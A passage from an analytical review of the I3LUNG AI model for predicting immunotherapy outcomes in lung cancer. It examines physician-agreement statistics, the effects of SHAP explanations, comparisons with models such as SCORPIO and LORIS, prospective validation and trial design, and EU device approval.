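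The derived counts are consistent with agreement on about 62 of the 100 patients in the first phase, without the model, and 83 in the second, with it. Doctors who call most patients responders will often agree by chance, here on about 57 patients in the first phase and 67 in the second. For the first phase, κ is therefore (0.62 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.11 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

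The rise in κ is no evidence that the doctors reasoned better, although UChicago Medicine says it suggests the tool promotes "more consistent clinical reasoning". Both doctors saw the same forecast for each patient, and both usually deferred to the forecast when they disagreed with it. Two doctors who copied their answers from the same random list would have a κ of 1. Consistency can still be valuable, since a patient's forecast shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty.

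### Predicting how long patients would live

The doctors found survival much harder to predict. They chose the correct range in 33 of 200 assessments (16.5%) without the model and 45 of 200 (22.5%) with it. Picking one of the five ranges at random would be right 20% of the time. Always choosing the most common range would do at least as well, because that range must contain at least a fifth of the patients. With 200 assessments, neither percentage is clearly different from 20%.

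The headline improvement of 36% in survival forecasts uses a looser definition of success. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the chosen range overlapped with the patient's true survival plus or minus 25%. For a patient who lived 10 months, that interval is 7.5 to 12.5 months, so both "6–12" and "12–18" count as correct. By this definition, the improvement was 14% for experts and 61% for non-experts. These figures are probably odds ratios, like the 37% for disease control.

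The researchers also gave two points for the correct range, one for a neighbouring range and none for anything else. The total score rose by 4.5% overall, 6.5% for non-experts and 2.5% for experts. Agreement between the paired doctors, measured with a version of κ that gives partial credit for close answers, rose from 0.14 to 0.34.

A doctor who puts a patient in the wrong range may still have a useful sense of the outlook. For example, the difference between 17 and 19 months matters little in a clinic. Confusing a patient likely to die within six months with one likely to live two years would be a serious mistake, so separate results for the shortest and longest ranges would be more useful to doctors than an average across all five.

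### The second look, the forecast and the charts

The doctors always worked without the model first. In the second phase, they reviewed the case again with the model's forecast and the SHAP charts, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the second look, the forecast and the charts.

Judging the cases a second time probably changed few answers by itself. The derived counts imply that the doctor and the model agreed in 124 assessments, and that no doctor then changed their answer. In the melanoma experiment, where at least two weeks passed between phases, doctors dropped 58 of 853 correct diagnoses even though the tool agreed with them. But the model's agreement may have reassured the I3LUNG doctors, so the only sure test would be to have some doctors judge the cases twice without the model's help.

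In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of a model's estimates and its explanations separately. They asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. As in I3LUNG, the clinicians with AI did not beat the model alone, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

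Results varied widely around the average. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than with the estimates alone, and age and experience did not predict who would benefit. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted the model or relied on it. An earlier prescribing experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, also found that adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly increase use of the advice.

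DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a skin diagnosis experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that found similar results for doctors but worse results for the public. Primary care physicians improved by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model also explained it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. Among people without medical training, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one.

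These explanations were images and text, so the results may not carry over to SHAP charts. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested SHAP with 63 surgeons and physicians who had to decide on blood products before operations. They were more willing to accept the AI's advice when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or no explanation. But the experiment measured acceptance, and an explanation that makes doctors accept more advice is harmful when the advice is wrong.

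The same problem affects studies that ask doctors what they think of explanations. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) had ten radiologists stage lung cancers with a simulated AI tool. Every type of explanation made the radiologists more willing to adopt the tool, and they found the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its answers. These ratings can't show whether the radiologists would have caught more of a real tool's mistakes.

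Some evidence suggests that explanations do little to protect doctors from bad AI advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing the cause of acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. The I3LUNG doctors followed right and wrong advice at nearly equal rates, which fits this pattern, although the study had no group that saw forecasts without SHAP explanations.

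Clinicians may want a different explanation for hard cases. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, most participants thought SHAP gave an excellent quick overview. When a prediction was uncertain, they wanted to see how it would change if some of the patient's values were different. The I3LUNG model could show this for changes in NLR or LDH, but not for changes in treatment.

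### From the experiment to the clinic

Improvements like the one in I3LUNG are common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found positive results in 76 of 87 comparisons between people working alone and people working with AI. These comparisons don't test whether a person working with AI does better than the AI alone.

Accuracy seemed to rise more among non-experts, from about 57% to 67%, than among experts, from about 57% to 62%, but neither group's improvement was statistically significant. These percentages are derived from the published odds ratios. Experts gained slightly more in sensitivity, the measure UChicago Medicine reports in its announcement. UChicago Medicine nevertheless says that non-experts improved most, which would matter for community hospitals without lung cancer specialists. It also describes the non-experts as coming from "other specialties", but all of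 them were oncologists or resident doctors, and they worked at hospitals in the I3LUNG consortium.

In practice, less experienced users may also enter poorer data. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the tool's result and 69.2% accurate after. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was scanning. The I3LUNG experiment didn't test the effect of data entry, because the doctors all worked from cleaned records.

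Wrong forecasts could also affect what doctors learn from their own patients. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an AI system wrongly told physicians that some patients were especially sensitive to a treatment. The physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective in them, although recovery rates showed no such difference. Most did not correct the error even when the treatment had no effect on anyone. An oncologist whose patients are labelled responders or non-responders could make the same mistake, and would have far fewer cases to learn from and wait months for each outcome.

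## What other prediction studies have found

Several other groups have built models to predict how well patients will do on immunotherapy, and most report scores at least as high as those of I3LUNG's model based on clinical and blood data. The models that combine the most kinds of data tend to have been tested the least rigorously.

Researchers were using machine learning to predict immunotherapy outcomes before I3LUNG. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Immunotherapy Efficacy in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2021) used routine blood and clinical data from 298 patients who had already had another treatment. Its predictions were 69% accurate, and the best of eight machine-learning models did about as well as plain logistic regression. Prelaj later led a systematic review of 90 studies that used AI to look for markers of benefit from immunotherapy. According to *Advancements in Radiomics for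 Immunotherapy of Non-small Cell Lung Cancer*, the review found that most of the markers looked promising, but that there was not yet strong evidence for changing practice immediately.

Two larger models rely mainly on routine data. *Prediction of checkpoint inhibitor immunotherapy efficacy for cancer using routine blood tests* (Yoo, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCORPIO, which uses 33 clinical and blood variables. *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced LORIS, which uses six: tumour mutational burden (TMB), earlier drug treatment, the blood protein albumin, NLR, age and cancer type. Measuring TMB for LORIS requires a broad gene test that many patients don't get.

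Other groups have used images to make predictions. *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response* (Rakaee, Tafavvoghi and colleagues, 2024) describes Deep-IO, a neural network trained on ordinary tissue slides. *Multimodal integration of radiology, pathology and genomics for prediction of response* (Vanguri, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes DyAM, a model that combines CT scans, PD-L1 slides and gene tests. *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction* (Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues, 2025), from the Institut Curie in Paris, uses clinical data, PET/CT scans, slides and gene activity.

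| Model | Inputs | Patients | Outcome | Headline score | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORPIO | Clinical and blood data | 9,745 with 21 cancers | Overall survival | 0.76, held-out patients from the training hospital | 0.73, another health system |
| LORIS | Clinical and blood data, TMB | 2,881 with 18 cancers | Objective response | 0.75 | Beat TMB in five unseen groups |
| Deep-IO | Tissue slides | 958 with NSCLC | Objective response | 0.75, held-out patients from the training hospital | 0.66, three outside hospitals |
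| DyAM | CT, PD-L1 slides, gene tests | 247 with NSCLC | Objective response | 0.80, cross-validation | No outside test of the full model |
| Institut Curie model | Clinical data, gene activity | 317 with NSCLC | Overall survival | 0.75 (C-index), cross-validation | No outside test |
| I3LUNG clinical-and-blood model | Clinical and blood data | 2,075 with NSCLC | Alive at 24 months | 0.74, held-out patients from the training hospitals | 0.60, one outside hospital |

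Scores are AUCs unless marked otherwise. The LORIS figure comes from the review *Artificial intelligence for optimization of immunotherapy*, which also gives an AUC of 0.74 for a version of LORIS built for lung cancer.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

DyAM's 0.80 is the highest score in the table, but that isn't enough to make it the best model, because the score comes from cross-validation at a single hospital. I3LUNG's multimodal models also looked excellent in that kind of test.

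A model's score also depends on which outcome it predicts. Yoo and colleagues tested SCORPIO on a second group of 2,104 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) in New York. It scored 0.76 for survival but only 0.64 for clinical benefit, which they could assess in 934 of these patients. At the Institut Curie, averaging the predictions of separate models gave an AUC of up to 0.81 for death within a year and 0.67 for progression within six months.

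The measures differ too. SCORPIO's survival score is a time-dependent AUC:

AUC(t) = the chance that a patient who died by time t had a higher risk score than a patient still alive at time t

Yoo and colleagues calculated SCORPIO's AUC at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months and reported the median of the five. A C-index also counts pairs of patients who died within weeks of each other, and those pairs are hard to rank. In the I3LUNG test set, for example, the AUC for 24-month survival was 0.74 and the C-index was 0.66. The Institut Curie's C-index of 0.75 therefore may or may not reflect better ranking than SCORPIO's AUC of 0.76.

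Testing a model on patients with different cancers can also raise its AUC. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with one cancer live two years, and 20 of 100 with another do. There are 10,000 ways to pair a patient who lived two years with one who did not. A model that knows only which cancer each patient has will rank the survivor higher in 6,400 of these pairs and tie in 3,200, for an AUC of 0.80. Within either cancer its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, so it would not help a lung oncologist predict which patients will survive.

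LORIS has cancer type as an input, so some of its pan-cancer score probably comes from this effect. SCORPIO doesn't, but the blood values it uses differ between cancers, so the effect may contribute to its score too. Yoo and colleagues also trained separate models for ten cancers, and SCORPIO did better than most of them, which suggests that it does more than distinguish cancer types. But the single-cancer models were trained on far fewer patients, which could also explain why they did worse.

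Ranking two models fairly requires running both on the same patients, with the same outcome. Yoo and colleagues did this with SCORPIO and nine models from the DyAM study. SCORPIO predicted survival better and clinical benefit about as well. Its advantage on survival is less impressive because Vanguri and colleagues had trained the DyAM models to predict objective response. The clinical benefit result is more interesting because it means that blood tests and a few clinical facts did about as well as scans, slides and gene tests.

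SCORPIO's developers ran that comparison, and they have an interest in the outcome. Several of them have applied for a patent on predicting immunotherapy response from routine blood tests and clinical data, according to MSK's *New AI Tool Uses Routine Blood Tests To Predict Immunotherapy Response*. LORIS and SCORPIO also share several authors, and both teams trained their models on MSK patients, as did the DyAM team, so the three studies are not fully independent of one another.

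### How far routine data go

Yoo and colleagues trained SCORPIO on 1,628 MSK patients with 17 types of cancer. They began with 48 variables, kept the 33 that were linked to survival, and averaged the forecasts of three algorithms. In 407 held-out patients, SCORPIO's median AUC for predicting survival was 0.76, compared with 0.50 for TMB.

They then sorted patients into three groups by risk score, using the same cut-offs everywhere. The table shows the share of each group that had clinical benefit.

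| Predicted risk | Held-out patients | Second MSK group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 56% | 65% |
| Intermediate | 29% | 52% |
| High | 12% | 33% |

The risk categories were in the right order in both groups, but "high risk" meant a 12% chance of benefit in the first group and 33% in the second. Both groups came from the same hospital, but more of the second group were on their first treatment (57% compared with 31%), which may explain much of the difference. A doctor who used the first group's percentages to advise patients in the second would have been far too pessimistic.

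SCORPIO's predictions depended most on chloride, albumin, haemoglobin, performance status and the share of white blood cells that are eosinophils. Albumin falls with inflammation and poor nutrition, and low haemoglobin means anaemia. Nearly every study that examined albumin or haemoglobin found at least one of them predictive. Albumin is one of the six inputs to LORIS, and low albumin was among the clearest signs of a poor outlook at the Institut Curie. In the 2021 study of 298 patients, haemoglobin and performance status were the strongest predictors.

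I3LUNG's nine variables include neither albumin nor haemoglobin. Adding them might improve the predictions, although both tend to be low in patients with a high NLR or a poor performance status. When the I3LUNG researchers let software choose from 227 features, the results were no better than with the nine variables picked by experts, so any gain is likely to be small.

The tests that hospitals routinely run also affect which inputs these models use. SCORPIO doesn't use LDH, one of I3LUNG's nine inputs, because at least 70% of the MSK patients had no recorded value. I3LUNG's model would be easier to use at a hospital that routinely measures LDH but seldom albumin, and SCORPIO would be easier at one that does the reverse.

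Complex algorithms have predicted little better than simple ones on data of this kind. Chang and colleagues compared 20 types of model for LORIS. An earlier random forest with 16 variables scored higher than their six-variable regression on the training data but lower on new patients, a typical sign of overfitting. Some neural networks and boosted trees matched the regression in cross-validation, but with a larger gap between their training and validation scores. I3LUNG's deep-learning model did no better overall than the simpler ones in the test set, though it held up better in Chicago.

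SCORPIO, like the I3LUNG model, may be mostly prognostic. Yoo and colleagues applied it to 6,629 MSK patients who had never received immunotherapy. It predicted survival in some cancers, but not significantly in cancers of the bladder, liver and bile ducts, oesophagus or ovary. They conclude that it works better for patients on immunotherapy. Lung cancer isn't one of their four examples, and the blood values for the patients who never had immunotherapy date from diagnosis, when many may have been less ill.

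Yoo and colleagues also tested SCORPIO in ten randomised trials of atezolizumab, but only in patients who received the drug. Stronger evidence should be available from the comparison groups in those trials, which would show whether the score predicts who benefits from atezolizumab. Li and colleagues tested similar scores in both arms of ten atezolizumab trials and found no clear sign that they predicted which patients with lung cancer would benefit.

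### When PD-L1 is easy to beat

Most of these papers compare their model with PD-L1, and PD-L1's own score varies a great deal.

| Patients | Treatment | Outcome | PD-L1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyAM | Immunotherapy without chemotherapy | Objective response | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Deep-IO, outside hospitals | Immunotherapy without chemotherapy | Objective response | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Institut Curie | With or without chemotherapy | Overall survival (C-index) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
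| I3LUNG test set | With or without chemotherapy | Alive at 24 months | 0.53 | 0.74 |

PD-L1 predicted outcomes fairly well in the two studies where no patients had chemotherapy, but little better than chance in the two where many did. This fits the idea that treatment choice hides much of PD-L1's predictive value in groups with mixed treatments.

At the Institut Curie, doctors chose the treatment largely by PD-L1. At least 114 of the 121 patients on pembrolizumab alone had PD-L1 of 50% or more, and all 56 patients with negative PD-L1 received pembrolizumab with chemotherapy. Median survival was about two years on either treatment, and Captier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups.

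The treatment and the outcome both vary across this table, so we can't tell which has more effect on how well PD-L1 predicts. PD-L1 may be better at predicting whether a tumour shrinks than how long a patient lives. Either way, PD-L1 is a weak predictor of survival in a mixed group, so it is easy for a model to beat. Deep-IO was compared with PD-L1 in a setting where PD-L1 predicts better, and only matched it.

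Lung-specific LORIS also had a harder comparison than I3LUNG because it predicts objective response. *Artificial intelligence for optimization of immunotherapy* reports that LORIS's AUC was 4–17% higher than PD-L1's in relative terms. A 4% gain here means an AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.71.

### Scores at new hospitals

Deep-IO shows that a slide model can be less accurate on patients from hospitals outside its training data. Rakaee and colleagues trained it on 521 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The network gives each small tile of a slide a score between 0 and 1, and the average is the patient's score. The AUC was 0.75 in 93 held-out Boston patients and 0.66 in 344 patients from Rome, Amsterdam and London.

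The Boston test set was small and the confidence interval was wide (0.62 to 0.85), so some of the drop may be due to chance. Results also differed between the European hospitals, with an AUC of 0.68 in Rome, 0.65 in London and 0.57 in Amsterdam. The confidence interval for Amsterdam includes 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing.

With a cut-off of 0.5, Deep-IO correctly labelled 217 of the 248 European non-responders but only 28 of the 96 responders. It was right for 71% of patients overall, slightly below the 72% that would result from labelling every patient a non-responder. The score still contained some information, and a lower cut-off would have identified more responders, but the model's original cut-off was of little use in these hospitals.

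Rakaee and colleagues also compared the third of patients with the highest Deep-IO scores with the patients whose PD-L1 was 50% or more. The response rates were 47% and 41%, respectively. This comparison gives Deep-IO a slight advantage because its group was smaller (about 115 people, against 149), and a smaller group picked from the top of a useful ranking tends to have a higher response rate.

SCORPIO's performance fell much less. Its median AUC for predicting survival was 0.73 in 1,159 patients from Mount Sinai, another New York health system, where liver and bile duct cancers were more common than lung cancer. Results in drug trials were more mixed. The median was 0.78 in a bladder cancer trial, compared with 0.81 for bladder cancer in ordinary care, and 0.67 in a kidney cancer trial, compared with 0.83 for kidney cancer in ordinary care.

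Yoo and colleagues suggest that SCORPIO does better in ordinary care than in trials because it was trained on a wide range of ordinary patients. Trials also exclude the frailest patients, which narrows the mix. Three of the 33 inputs were missing from every trial, so the software had to estimate them.

Missing inputs are a problem for LORIS too. The paper lists no albumin or NLR values for two of its outside groups, which include 309 patients with lung cancer. The model presumably used substitute values for these two of its six inputs, so the results in those groups are weaker evidence of how well the full model would perform.

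Forecasts of survival seem to hold up better in new groups of patients than forecasts of response. SCORPIO's score for clinical benefit fell from 0.71 to 0.64 between two groups from the same hospital, while its survival score barely changed. In I3LUNG, the C-index for overall survival held steady in Chicago, while the simpler model's forecasts of disease control fell to near chance. This may be because frailty and widespread disease shorten life everywhere, whereas response also depends on the drugs given and on how often doctors scan patients. The pattern isn't perfect, since I3LUNG's AUC for 24-month survival also fell sharply.

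### Whether scans, slides and gene data add anything

The studies differ most on whether combining data sources improves prediction. I3LUNG found large gains from images in cross-validation but no reliable gains beyond it. Vanguri et al. and Captier et al. both conclude that combining sources works, but neither had outside patients to test the combination on.

In the DyAM study, PD-L1 alone had an AUC of 0.73, while CT features and gene tests each had 0.65. DyAM combined all three with attention weights, much as I3LUNG's intermediate fusion does, and reached 0.80. When Vanguri and colleagues averaged the separate predictions instead, the AUC was 0.72, slightly below PD-L1 alone, so the whole gain over PD-L1 depended on how they combined the sources.

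DyAM hasn't worked equally well elsewhere. Captier and colleagues rebuilt it for their own patients and found it the best choice for one of four outcomes, progression within six months. Simple averaging was best for overall survival and for death within a year. In I3LUNG, adding data sources didn't improve attention-based fusion, even in cross-validation.

Vanguri and colleagues checked parts of their model on other MSK patients. In 50 people with CT scans, the AUC for the combined lesions was 0.55 with one method and 0.65 with another, and both intervals included 0.5, which is no better than chance. The review *Immunotherapy* (2026) treats the study as a proof of principle, which seems right.

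DyAM also doesn't include routine blood tests, so its AUC doesn't measure what images add to them. In a separate analysis, Vanguri and colleagues put the DyAM score into a Cox model with albumin, a ratio similar to NLR, and other clinical variables. The DyAM score and both blood measures were significantly linked to outcome, so the images and genes seem to provide some information that the blood tests don't. But the DyAM score came from the same cross-validation, so any optimistic bias from it would also affect this analysis.

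The Institut Curie study is the closest to I3LUNG because it has a clinical baseline. Here are its C-indices for overall survival, with the better of two types of algorithm used for each source.

| Data | C-index |
|---|---|
| Slides | 0.59 |
| PET/CT | 0.61 |
| Clinical data | 0.67 |
| Gene activity | 0.69 |
| Clinical data and gene activity | 0.75 |

The best combination for predicting survival contains no images. Most of the gain came from bulk RNA sequencing, which measures how active thousands of genes are in a ground-up piece of tumour. High activity of genes typical of dendritic cells was associated with longer survival. Dendritic cells show fragments of tumour proteins to T cells, so a link with immunotherapy outcomes makes biological sense. The gene tests in I3LUNG detect mutations in DNA and can't show which immune cells a tumour contains. The two studies' results on images agree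 more than their abstracts suggest, but I3LUNG provides no evidence for or against the finding on gene activity.

PET/CT did help predict one outcome, death within a year. Adding it to clinical data and gene activity gave the highest AUC for that outcome, 0.81. The PET models relied mainly on the total volume of active tumour throughout the body, which I3LUNG could not measure because it outlined only the main lung tumour.

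These figures are uncertain, partly because Captier and colleagues scored the models on only the 80 of 317 patients who had all four kinds of data. They report an AUC of 0.81 ± 0.03, but the ±0.03 measures only the variation between repeats of cross-validation on the same patients. If a third of the 77 patients in that analysis died within a year, the usual 95% margin of error would be about ±0.11.

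The 80 patients were also fitter than the other 237. Only one had a performance status of 2 or worse, compared with 35 of the others. As in Chicago, a clinical model could therefore gain little from performance status, which would make the other data sources look more valuable than they would in an ordinary clinic.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. For predicting death within a year, boosted trees scored 0.59 on the clinical data, while a linear model scored 0.73. The combination, which used boosted trees, scored 0.81, a large improvement over 0.59 but a moderate one over 0.73.

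The case for combining data sources looks weaker in a larger group of 265 patients, many of whom were missing some sources. Captier and colleagues tried 56 multimodal models for each outcome and measured how well each separated high-risk from low-risk patients. Depending on the outcome, between one and seven of the 56 did better than the best clinical model. Of the 67 patients in the best multimodal model's highest-risk quarter, 35 (52%) died within a year, compared with 27 of 67 (40%) in the clinical model's. Both models' lowest-risk quarters had a death rate of 14%. If the difference is real, it would help doctors find patients who need more than standard treatment, but it may be partly due to chance because the researchers singled out this model for having the lowest p-value.

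The largest of these studies to use CT is by Saad's team, which built the Deep-CT model before A-STEP. The model used chest scans from 976 patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Surgery*. *Advancements in Radiomics for Immunotherapy of Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that adding the scans to clinical data raised the C-index for overall survival from 0.70 to 0.75. That gain is plausible, and much smaller than the 0.20 rise in AUC in I3LUNG's cross-validation.

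Deep-IO provides the best evidence that images add predictive information, because it was tested on patients from outside hospitals. Among the European patients, those with scores above the median had 0.53 times the hazard of death of the others, after adjustment for PD-L1, performance status, earlier treatment, tumour type, sex and age. The analysis didn't adjust for blood tests, so some of the information in the slides might overlap with NLR or LDH.

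A hazard ratio like this reflects only a limited ability to rank patients. If one group has 0.53 times the hazard of the other, a random member of the first has a 0.65 probability, or 1 / (1 + 0.53), of outliving a random member of the second. But the split can't rank two patients on the same side of the median, and half of all pairs are like that, so its C-index would be only about 0.58.

Adding PD-L1 to Deep-IO raised the AUC for response in Europe from 0.66 to 0.70. PD-L1 alone had an AUC of 0.67, and the difference between that and the combination is well within the margin of error. But 51% of patients with high values of both responded, compared with 9% of those with low values of both. Deep-IO had an AUC of 0.74 in patients with PD-L1 of 1–49%, for whom doctors would like to know whether immunotherapy alone is enough. However, only 61 patients were in this group, and the AUC was 0.53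 in patients with negative PD-L1.

These results suggest that images are more likely to improve predictions modestly than to improve them greatly or not at all. The gains shrink under stricter tests, and none of these studies has shown a clear improvement over a good model based on clinical and blood data in patients from another hospital. Gene activity looks more promising than scans or slides, but the evidence for that comes from only 80 patients in Paris.

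### Forecasts that wait for the first weeks of treatment

The models described so far all use data from before treatment. Some researchers instead track how the patient's blood changes once treatment starts. An early example is iSEND, which combines sex, performance status and NLR with the later change in NLR. According to *Peripheral blood biomarkers for predicting response to PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors*, iSEND separated 159 patients on nivolumab by how soon their cancer progressed, but it was only validated internally.

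Tumour DNA in the blood may be a more direct signal. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a prospective study by Bratman and colleagues in which a fall in tumour DNA after two cycles of pembrolizumab predicted longer survival. DIREct-On, a model for advanced NSCLC, combines this early change with the mutational burden in the blood and the number of killer T cells, both measured before treatment. The combination performed better than any of the three measurements alone, according to *Peripheral blood biomarkers in PD-1/PD-L1 immunotherapy* (2026).

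Such a model can use evidence of whether the drug is working, which scans and blood tests taken before the first dose can't provide. It can't help choose the first treatment, but it could help a doctor decide a few weeks later whether to continue, add chemotherapy or switch.

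## Prospective testing and the route to clinical use

All the I3LUNG results so far come from patients whose outcomes were already on record when the researchers trained their models. Prelaj and colleagues describe three further steps. A second usability study, which tests the multimodal model with doctors, is already running. In a "silent" validation in about 2,000 new patients, the models make forecasts that the treating doctors don't see. The last step, a randomised trial in ordinary care to support regulatory approval, is still at the planning stage. The researchers expect the tool to reach clinics within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029.

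### 200 new patients or 2,000

The *Nature Medicine* article gives the size of the prospective validation as more than 2,000 patients, and UChicago Medicine's announcement says the same six hospitals are now enrolling them. Most other descriptions of the project give about 200. The registry entry, NCT05537922, as copied at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists 2,200 patients in total, of whom more than 2,000 are past patients and about 200 are new patients with detailed molecular data. The US National Cancer Institute and UChicago Medicine's trial page give the same numbers.

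The registry entry is probably out of date. Another copy lists its last update as 6 January 2023, and the total of 2,200 is smaller than the 2,396 past patients the researchers have already enrolled. Both figures for new patients could be right if about 200 have molecular profiling and the rest have only the data required to run the models. This isn't explicit in the article, though, and the registry entry contains no plan for the larger group, so outsiders can't check which outcome and cut-off the researchers chose in advance.

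The larger group gives a much more precise estimate of the AUC. If half of the patients survive to the chosen time point, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.07 with 200 patients and ±0.02 with 2,000. A study of 200 patients could confirm that the model predicts better than chance, but it couldn't show whether adding scans raises the AUC by 0.03.

According to the registry entry, new patients must be about to start immunotherapy as their first treatment for advanced disease. They must also have a performance status of 2 or better, a stored tumour sample and no driver alterations. This group will be more uniform than the patients in the published study, about a third of whom had already received another treatment. It will also be closer to the population a future tool would serve, although it will lack patients too ill for an adequate biopsy.

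VHIO leads the sequencing of tumour samples from all the hospitals, including measurements of gene activity. These data could be valuable, because gene activity was the most promising addition in the Institut Curie study. However, according to the registry entry, the 200 patients will be used to "validate" the first model by creating a new one, and 200 is a small number to split between building a model and testing it.

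### What a silent validation adds

In a silent validation, the researchers fix the model first, record its forecast for each new patient, and wait for the outcome. They can't choose among dozens of models after seeing which did best, as they could in cross-validation. The published study used cleaned records. If the silent validation instead uses records as they stand on the day of treatment, the researchers can also measure how often LDH or PD-L1 is missing in practice and how much this reduces accuracy.

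Hiding the forecasts from doctors keeps the test fair. Suppose the model wrongly gives a patient little chance of living six months. A doctor who sees this might recommend comfort care without cancer drugs, and if the patient then died within six months for lack of those drugs, the forecast would appear to have been right.

With 2,000 patients, the researchers could also check calibration properly and repeat the fairness audit with enough people to detect moderate gaps. But they would learn little about how the models would perform at other hospitals from a validation at the same six.

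### What the second usability study could fix

The first physician experiment couldn't separate the effects of a second look, the forecast and the explanation. A second study could randomly assign doctors to review cases again with no new information, with the forecast alone, or with the forecast and its SHAP chart. The published article gives no design for a second study, so it isn't clear whether the researchers will do this.

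Testing the multimodal model with doctors now is a slightly odd choice, since its advantage over the model using only clinical and blood data was not consistent in new patients. Doctors may trust a forecast more when it draws on scans and slides, and that extra trust would be misplaced if the forecast is no more accurate.

### What a randomised trial would have to detect

Only the randomised trial can show whether patients do better when their doctors use the tool. A "pragmatic" trial is run in ordinary care with few restrictions on who can join. The researchers would have to decide whether to randomise patients, doctors or whole hospitals. If a doctor uses the tool for some patients but not others, what the doctor learns from the forecasts may also affect how the other patients are treated, which would hide some of the tool's effect.

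The trial might need to be very large, because the tool can help only those patients whose treatment it changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in two-year survival at the usual significance level, the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the survival rates without and with the tool. Suppose 40% of patients live two years in ordinary care, the tool changes treatment for one patient in five, and the change raises those patients' chance of living that long by 10 percentage points. Two-year survival in the whole group then rises only from 40% to 42%, so the trial needs about 9,500 patients per group.

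A smaller trial would randomise only the patients for whom the tool and the doctor disagree. Assuming the same 10-point gain, it would need about 385 patients per group, but researchers would have to screen nearly 4,000 people to find them. They could also choose an outcome that can be measured sooner than survival, such as serious side effects, and aim to show that survival is not much worse.

### Whether the timetable is realistic

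Two to three years is a short time for prospective testing. A patient who starts treatment in September 2026 can't reach the 24-month outcome before September 2028. By May 2027, when the project's final results are due, the researchers can know that outcome only for patients who started by May 2025. The six hospitals needed 11 years of treatment records to supply the first 2,396 patients. They surely treat more people with immunotherapy now than in 2012, but they would still have to enrol patients much faster than before.

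If the randomised trial began in early 2027, recruited for a year and followed every patient for two years, it would end in early 2030. To be in clinics by late 2029, the tool would need approval before the trial finished or on the basis of an outcome measured earlier.

### The tool for doctors and the tool for patients

According to CORDIS, the project's decision support system for physicians shows predicted outcomes such as overall survival and progression-free survival, each with the accuracy of the prediction. Showing the accuracy is a good idea, but accuracy measured across a group can mislead at a particular hospital. A doctor in Chicago who relied on the test-set AUC of 0.71 for disease control would have had false confidence in the predictions. The project will also study whether the system reduces doctors' mental fatigue and their difficulty in deciding.

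The patient decision aid explains the disease and the treatment options. Patients answer questions about their quality of life and their wishes, such as how much risk of side effects they would accept and how long they want treatment to last, and the aid then suggests options to discuss with their doctor. In June 2025, VHIO said a validated prototype was available, with survival and quality-of-life information for each treatment. Those survival figures would have to come from trials or another model, because the clinical-and-blood model has no input for treatment.

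To help design the aid, Sebri, Dorangricchia and colleagues held four online focus groups with 22 patients from the Milan cancer institute, reported in *The Implementation of Decision Aids During Medical Consultations for Lung Cancer Patients* (2025). Some patients hoped to learn about every possible side effect in advance to be prepared, while others preferred to hear about side effects only if they occurred. Some wanted a say in the treatment, but others were frightened by being asked to choose and preferred to leave the decision to the medical team. Several liked the idea of booklets or videos that they could show their families, though general material could raise doubts with no specialist there to answer them. Sebri and colleagues conclude that information should be tailored to each patient's preferences. All the participants were volunteers from one hospital, so patients elsewhere may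 hold a wider range of views.

According to the registry entry, such aids have been shown to reduce decisional conflict, meaning a patient's uncertainty and distress about a choice. Villalobos, Unsöld and colleagues tested one in a single-centre randomised trial, *The Heidelberg Decision Aid for Patients With Lung Cancer (HELP)* (2024). The main outcome was how clear patients were about their own attitude to the decision. Most patients found the aid helpful, but it did not reduce decisional conflict, which was very high in 57.6% of patients. About 64% felt poorly informed. A survival forecast that ranks patients wrongly about a third of the time may not make them feel more certain.

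### Approval in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is a medical device. Its risk class is IIa by default, IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that might lead a doctor to withhold cancer drugs could well belong in one of the two higher classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must review devices in all three classes before they are sold, and class III devices generally need a clinical investigation.

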